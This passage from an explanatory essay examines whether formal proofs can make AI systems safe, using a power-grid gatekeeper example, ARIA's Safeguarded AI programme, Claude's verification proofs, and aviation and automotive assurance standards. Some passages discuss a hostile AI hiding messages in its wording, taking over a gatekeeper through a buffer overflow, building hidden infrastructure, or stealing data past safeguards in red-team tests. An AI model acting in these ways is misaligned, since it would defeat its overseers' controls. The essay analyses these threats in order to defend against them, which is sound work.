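Hatfield-Dodds objected that the weights of large neural networks are far too complicated to prove things about. Ammann largely agreed but replied that the framework doesn't require such proofs. In the grid example, the verifier checks the plan without examining the network that produced it. This fully answers the objection about weights, but it makes the guarantee depend entirely on the world model and the specification, which is where Hatfield-Dodds thinks the real difficulty lies.

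If the AI also sets electricity prices, it could satisfy the grid specification by making power so expensive that people turn off their heating, since lower demand is easier to meet. The engineers could add a limit on prices, but only if they thought of this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss it as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks what people want in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They conclude that specifications for capable AI systems may have to be very accurate.

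Ammann replied that engineers needn't specify everything people want. They can specify which states the system must avoid, or just require that a simple backup controller can always take over. For the island, the requirement could be that human operators can restore normal supply within ten minutes of switching the AI off. Engineers can define that in physical terms, so the reply works for control problems of this kind, but it doesn't help with harms that a backup can't undo.

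Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to general AI when they argue that guarantees are needed. The framework's own examples support this complaint. One is translating code from C to Rust, where the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do. Another is medical diagnosis, where the world model is "a model of the human body", and nobody knows how to build one accurate enough for a proof.

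Ammann accepted much of this. The 2025 reply restricts the approach to domains that scientists understand well and where small differences don't quickly grow into large ones, such as grids and supply chains. Ammann argued that many narrow applications could still protect society broadly, for example by securing critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable case for funding the research, but the proposal no longer includes a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

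Hatfield-Dodds is less convincing on monitoring. He called it an excellent idea but said that anyone who believed they had a guarantee would find it pointless. That criticism applies only to someone who promises safety without conditions. The grid guarantee holds only while demand stays between 480 and 520 MW, so the operators need a monitor to detect when demand leaves that range.

### Harm through human psychology

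Another critic asked how anyone could model human psychology cautiously, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one.

This is workable for the grid. The world model needs to cover only how much electricity people use, and the range for the whole island can be fairly narrow because individual choices average out. For a chatbot that advises one person, the world model would have to include people who do something terrible after reading a harmless sentence, so almost no response would pass. Ammann agreed that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots.

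Ammann proposed keeping the AI away from people instead. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit, so it couldn't hide a message in its choice of words. In the grid example, the operators could ask for the cheapest plan that passes, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. With one plan per half-hour, the AI could send at most 48 bits a day, enough to spell a six-letter word.

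This reply works well for tasks that have a single best solution. But the AI has to prove that no better plan exists, which is usually much harder than proving that one plan is safe. Ammann suggested relaxing the requirement by limiting how much information the AI can convey through its choice of answer. Most things people want from a language model, such as advice or an essay, have no single correct answer, so the reply again limits the claim to fewer tasks.

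### Undecidability and unknown targets

Some critics argue that general verification is impossible, citing the undecidability of the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, and the same is true of most interesting questions about what programs do.

Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify every possible program. Engineers can design a system so that its safety can be proved, and a gatekeeper can refuse any program without a proof. The gatekeeper will reject some safe programs, but the only harm is the lost work. This fully answers the objection.

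A related difficulty remains, which another critic illustrated with an old database server somewhere on the internet. A programmer can prove that a program is secure against attack, because the proof is only about that program. To prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, the programmer would need a specification that covers the bug. Each message the program sends might look normal. The problem is harder in biology, because nobody has the "source code" of the system that might be harmed.

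Omohundro said his main aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, rather than to prove that an AI is harmless. A critic replied that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous. Proofs would therefore lead to control only if everyone adopted them.

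### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the framework into practice since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, originally led by David Dalrymple. ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. It planned to fund a team to develop the necessary machine learning.

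In November 2025, ARIA cancelled that part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway, so a special team would add little. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

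*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for the change. One is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move £18 million from machine learning to the tools. The other is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Ammann, who wrote the thesis and was by then the programme's director, puts cybersecurity first. Grid balancing remains among the later applications, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

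The programme now starts where the critics had the fewest doubts about world models, although neither reason for doing so is an admission that they were right. For software, the world model describes a processor and an operating system, which people designed and documented. Hatfield-Dodds had said that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. Others answered that it matters for AI safety because somebody could steal a powerful model. A verified firewall would help against thieves and against an AI that attacks a grid from outside, but it would not show that an AI running the grid makes safe plans.

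The second reason lends some support to another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that restricting AI to a tool without goals of its own is unstable and uncompetitive because others can deploy AI without such limits. Omohundro replied that an AI that accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. His reply assumes that people can state all their problems formally, which is the point in dispute, and it doesn't give competitors any reason to accept the restriction.

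### What cheap proofs change

Critics also doubted that AI would speed up formal verification soon enough to matter, but events have so far favoured the supporters on this point. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians who started a project to formalize the theorem in 2024 had expected it to take years.

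In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, all in OSS-Fuzz. This Google project looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running programs on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether they crash.

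A fuzz test is already a partial specification, because it calls part of a library and treats any crash as a fault. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB causes a failure. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

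Claude's proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody could read that much, but the proof checker Rocq checks every step. OpenNET reports roughly 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, which can let an attacker take control.

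EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 particular ways of calling the libraries. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't establish that its output is correct, so an image library that turned every photograph into a black square could have the same guarantee.

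The proofs also concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. Because the proofs are about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. But most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, and compiling a library for x86 produces different machine code that the proofs don't cover. Bugs in the source code would usually show up in both versions, so the work still makes x86 users safer.

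This gap is already narrowing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. Zellic and V12 believe it is the first of its kind. Leip notes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

When proofs become easier to produce, errors in the specification and the world model matter more. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, so a mathematician can easily check that the computer proved the right theorem. For a software library, people also have to check the model of the processor and the operating system. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that AI-written formal proofs are very effective at finding bugs but don't yet settle whether code is correct, because the main difficulty now lies in the specifications and models. They work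 for a company that sells verification, but Ammann makes the same point about ARIA's programme and wants tools that help people audit specifications.

AI can help write specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude on Clever, a benchmark for writing code together with proofs. Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems, but people still have to judge whether they are valid. If the same AI also writes the program, the specification and the program lack the independence that De Millo and colleagues thought essential.

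In the grid example, the proof was a single sum, so easier proofs would save almost no work. They would let the engineers use a much more detailed model, with every power line and changes from second to second. But they would not shorten the 171 years of observation needed to show that the model fails in at most one half-hour in a million.

### Software around the AI and the AI's own behaviour

It is easy to read news of AI-written proofs as progress towards proving that AI systems are safe. The October 2026 proofs are about software libraries, and Claude's role was to write them. They provide no evidence about how Claude itself behaves. On the island's grid, engineers might want to prove three quite different things:

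| Subject of the proof | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper's software | No rejected plan reaches the grid | Whether plans that pass are safe |
| One plan | The battery covers every case in the world model | Whether the real grid stays within the model |
| The AI that makes the plans | Every plan it will ever propose meets the specification | Whether the specification and the world model are right |

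Proofs about the gatekeeper's software are becoming practical. Suppose the AI sends its plans as XML files, which the gatekeeper reads with libexpat. An earlier version of libexpat had a bug that might have let a hostile AI take over the gatekeeper by sending a file that caused a buffer overflow, even if the verifier was perfect. A proof that no file of up to 64 MB can cause a memory error rules out this attack for files within that limit, as long as the gatekeeper runs the verified program on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes.

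Engineers can already prove a plan safe when the world model is simple, and AI should extend this to more complicated world models. Nobody can prove that a large AI model will propose only safe plans, but the gatekeeper makes such a proof unnecessary for safety. If the AI proposes only bad plans, the gatekeeper rejects them all and the operators have to do the planning themselves.

A chatbot has no equivalent of the battery calculation. Proofs about the software around it can support restrictions like the file rule described earlier, but they can't limit what the chatbot tells its user or what the user then does.

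## How engineers and regulators count formal evidence

Engineers who certify aircraft start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to what each component must do. They don't choose a property to prove until near the end of this process. Regulators then weigh the proof alongside tests, design records and arguments.

### From a hazard to a property

A hazard analysis lists the ways a function can fail and how severe each failure would be. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) carried out a hazard analysis for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They work for GE, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the study but has not adopted it as policy.

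In their design, three cameras each feed a perception unit, which consists of an input filter and a neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's heading relative to the runway and its distance from the centreline. The flight management system combines the estimates and tells the autopilot how to steer.

The engineers considered what would happen if each function were lost or gave wrong outputs that nobody noticed. Either failure could prevent a safe landing, which is catastrophic, so the system needs level A, the strictest level of design assurance in aviation. The table shows how they worked down from the hazard and the decisions people have to make at each step.

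| Step | Result | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Incorrect steering during landing | Which failures to list, and how severe they are |
| System requirement | Each perception unit computes the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline | How accurate the angle must be |
| Network requirement | The network computes this angle when it receives a filtered image | Which images the filter should let through |
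| Training data requirement | The data include all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output | Which variations are known |
| Requirement on the flight management system | It announces a failure when all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row | How big a difference counts, and how long is too long |

Paul and colleagues offer these requirements as illustrations. None specifies a required accuracy, so nobody could prove the second or third as written. The last one helps only if the three networks make different mistakes. The network in the study had an average error score of 15.7 on night images, against 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions. If all three units make the same error in the dark, they will output the same wrong heading and the flight management system will announce nothing. The training images also came only from a simulated camera on the right wing, whereas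 the design has cameras on the nose and left wing too.

The chain contains no property for a verifier to check, although the network is small enough to verify. Its creators shrank the images to 8 by 16 pixels so they could analyse the network with Marabou. To deal with poor robustness, the GE engineers instead wrote a requirement on the training data. This requirement addresses a cause of the problem, but a proof would show whether the problem remains.

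Suppose, using invented numbers, that the aircraft rolls 1,000 m after touchdown and can drift 15 m sideways before a wheel leaves the runway. If the heading estimate is off by an angle e throughout and nothing corrects the drift, the aircraft ends up 1,000 × tan(e) metres to one side. An error of 0.5 degrees moves it 8.7 m, leaving 6.3 m for wind, steering errors and an off-centre touchdown. The engineers therefore require the estimate to be within 0.5 degrees of the true heading.

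For a test image x with true heading θ, let l = θ − 0.5 and u = θ + 0.5. The property to prove is

max(f(z) − u, l − f(z)) ≤ 0

for every image z whose pixels are all within two brightness levels of x, where f(z) is the network's estimate. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, uses a formula of this kind for surrogate models, which are networks that stand in for another calculation.

A verifier can settle this last step, but engineers have to justify everything before it, including the choice of two brightness levels. If ice doubles the roll to 2,000 m, an error of 0.5 degrees produces a drift of 17 m, and the aircraft leaves the runway even though the proof is still correct.

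### Checking the specification

Engineers can test a specification much as they test a program, for example by checking whether anything could violate it. If someone types a lower limit above the matching upper limit, no input meets the conditions, so a verifier can prove any property. Engineers can easily detect this by having the verifier try to prove something absurd, such as that the heading is always above 1,000 degrees. If it succeeds, the conditions contradict each other.

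A specification can also be too easy to meet. A network that always outputs "0 degrees" is perfectly stable, but it fails the property above on any test image where the aircraft points more than half a degree away from the runway's direction. This useless network would pass if every test image showed an aligned aircraft, so the engineers also need images of misaligned aircraft.

They can look for such weaknesses by testing the specification on systems they know are bad. The GE study includes a network trained only on afternoon images, which had an error score of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. A specification for landings at any hour is too weak if it accepts this network. Engineers can also make bad systems deliberately, for example by adding a degree to every output or swapping left and right. Fonseca and colleagues took the same approach with IronFleet. This method reveals only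 the kinds of fault that somebody thinks to introduce.

Paul and colleagues want customers, safety engineers, AI engineers and regulators to agree on the conditions in which a system will operate. They also want the data for developing its neural network kept separate from the data for qualifying it, so that neither activity influences the other. But separate datasets can still omit the same conditions. If both come from one simulated runway, they won't show how the network performs at another airport.

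Accident records can help reviewers find missing requirements, including ones for failures the designers didn't imagine. For each case of an aircraft leaving a runway, reviewers can ask which requirement a similar failure would have broken. If an aircraft slid off a wet runway while its heading readings were correct, no requirement on the network would have been broken, so the engineers need a requirement on another part of the system. The same exercise would show that requiring a car to recognise pedestrians at crosswalks is not enough, because Uber's car could have met that requirement and still hit Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing away from a crosswalk. Accident records are least useful for new kinds of system, which have few past accidents and may fail in new ways.

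### The safety case and its doubts

Engineers bring all this evidence together in a safety case. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) use the broader term "assurance case" for claims about a system and the evidence-based argument that justifies them. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true.

This rule is demanding. Suppose engineers have proved the heading property for 10,000 test images and want to conclude that the estimate will be within 0.5 degrees on every landing. The conclusion doesn't follow without the further claim that every image the cameras produce will be within two brightness levels of a test image, and that claim is plainly false. The engineers must therefore weaken the conclusion or find other evidence. If the argument only had to make the conclusion likely, they could leave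 that claim out.

The remaining doubt is then whether the supporting claims are true. Engineers call a specific reason for doubt, such as "all the images show the same runway," a defeater. They can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system, or record it as a risk that someone must accept. Paul and colleagues mention earlier work that used defeaters to examine arguments about three machine-learning systems.

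If a conclusion depends on five claims and each has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5 per cent. A proof that removes nearly all doubt about one claim lowers this limit only to about 4 per cent.

The GE argument shows where a proof would fit. It uses three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as a route to approval for software that existing standards can't handle:

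- Intent: the defined behaviour is what people want.
- Correctness: the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

A proof about the network mainly supports Correctness. Innocuity is harder to show, because nobody can identify which parts of a neural network are unnecessary for meeting a requirement. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to list every way the network could contribute to a hazard and to write a requirement to guard against each, for either the network or a component that uses its output. They acknowledge that proving such a list complete is hard.

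A safety case also has to stay valid as the system changes. The main claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) covers the system's whole lifecycle, within its defined scope. Retraining the network would therefore mean re-examining every claim that relied on a proof about the old weights.

### Guarding the network instead

In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need to understand critical components almost completely, and that this is infeasible for neural networks. They prefer to trust the network as little as possible and guard it with simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional methods. The fallback controllers described earlier are guards of this kind.

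The runway system could check the network's heading estimates against other sources. Charts give the direction of each runway, and an aircraft's inertial instruments measure its heading without a camera. If those two sources together give the relative heading to within 0.2 degrees, a short program could reject any network estimate that differs from theirs by more than 0.3 degrees. Every estimate it accepted would then be within 0.5 degrees of the truth, however badly the network performed on other images. This would meet the heading requirement without any proof about the network.

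But if the instruments are that accurate, the aircraft hardly needs the network's heading estimate. Guards are more valuable when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a route that must avoid known obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that a guard for a self-driving car must detect other road users, which usually requires machine learning. They suggest using several different perception systems, but these may share mistakes too.

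Open-ended tasks raise a more serious objection. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop agreed that an action's harm depends on its context. They gave the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of somebody who needs assistance. A guard that checks only the action can't distinguish the two cases. A guard that judges a chatbot's medical advice would have to know a great deal about medicine and the patient, so it would be about as hard to assure as the chatbot. The objection is convincing for judging answers, but simple guards can still restrict what a model can do, such as which files it can change.

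### Aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has covered formal methods for neural networks in more detail than most regulators. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA sets objectives for developers and suggests ways to meet them. It calls formal methods promising for showing robustness in adverse conditions, but adds that current research seems limited to "local evaluations", meaning proofs around individual inputs. It also suggests using formal methods to find inputs that cause errors, which developers can then add to the training data. This use improves the network but doesn't necessarily prove anything about the final version.

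EASA is more definite about the step from the trained network to the onboard program. It expects developers to need specific methods, such as formal ones, to verify that conversion and optimisation have not damaged the network's properties. The implementation premise in the argument described earlier is that these properties are preserved.

EASA lets developers use Winograd algorithms and other optimisations at this stage, provided they confirm that the network's behaviour stays the same within stated tolerances. But Jia and Rinard's results with a Winograd algorithm suggest that a tolerance that is harmless for accuracy can still make a certificate false. Engineers should therefore include the tolerance in the proof. For example, if the program on the aircraft must be within 0.5 degrees of the truth but may differ from the trained network by 0.01 degrees, they should prove that the trained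 network is within 0.49 degrees of the truth.

The concept paper also discusses guarantees from learning theory, which limit how much worse a network may do on new data than on its training data. One such limit is

√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures how flexible the family of models is. With the 179,327 training images in the GE study, a d of 10,000 and a δ of 0.001, the limit is 0.45. For a classifier, that would allow an error rate 45 percentage points higher on new images than on the training images. EASA likewise notes that for large models these limits are often too loose unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

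In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace had earlier looked for ways to use formal methods when assuring systems that contain machine learning. In a presentation of the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) describes proposing these methods as a means of meeting several key certification objectives. The test case was a network that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last, which suits formal methods much better than a camera system does. Engineers could, for example, require that the predicted life never increases when a reading shows more wear, a requirement they can define exactly.

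None of this is a final rule. EASA says the second issue is not definitive guidance. A third issue, open for comment until August 2026, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human supervision (EASA, 2026). EASA also proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had yet to respond to comments on them, and that a second proposal would apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

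Developers don't know which methods regulators will accept. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives on operating conditions. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects, including requirements, robustness testing, representative data, monitoring and a clear link to the safety assessment, but does not mention formal methods.

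That paper has a sensible rule for AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such checks, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning would apply to neural network verifiers, and it is a reason to prefer those that produce proofs a separate program can check.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also still writing the industry's own standard, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Their presentation of an earlier draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. That draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It also excludes uses that need an assurance level stricter than C, so it couldn't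 support approval of GE's level A runway system, whatever anyone proved about the network.

The committee still requires a hazard assessment and sets requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. It treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable errors. A proof could show that a network meets a threshold for certain inputs, but engineers would still need the hazard assessment to justify the threshold.

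### Road vehicles

Two published ISO documents are the most relevant for cars. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera system works as designed but misreads an unusual scene. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and show that few unknown ones remain. A proof helps with a known scenario when its input set describes that scenario, but it can't show that the engineers have thought of every scenario.

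ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument that links evidence about the AI to the vehicle's safety. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard requires.

Engineers who want to use proofs in such an argument can consult *ISO/IEC 24029-2* (ISO/IEC, 2023), which covers neural networks in general. It defines criteria such as stability and reachability, and describes which formal methods suit which networks. It can help an engineer state and check a property, but whether the property makes a car safe depends on the hazard analysis.

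| Text | Field | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Aviation | Published in 2024, not definitive guidance |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Aviation | Proposed, comments closed in August |
| EASA's first AI regulations | Aviation | Proposed, replies to comments pending in September |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aviation | Draft |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Final standard |
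| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published specification |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Neural networks generally | Final standard |

A proof about a network is not sufficient by itself under any of these texts. Even with a perfect proof, a developer would still have to satisfy the rest of EASA's proposed regulations, including those on human factors and ethics.

### Frontier AI models

Researchers have begun to sketch safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and these rely mainly on experimental evidence. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues want to show that a hypothetical language model agent working inside an AI company won't smuggle out sensitive information. A red team, which plays the attacker, builds models that try to do so in a test environment, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them.

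The argument then depends on the claims that the red team drew out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards work at least as well in actual use, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the test results. None of these claims is a theorem, and the first is especially hard to establish because a better red team might have found an attack that this one missed.

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the Assurance 2.0 method to another such argument, that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. They found it difficult to quantify their confidence in this claim, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. A formal proof could still support part of such a case, for instance by showing that the software confining an agent blocks every unapproved network connection. The company would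 still have to show that the agent can't leak information through an approved connection.
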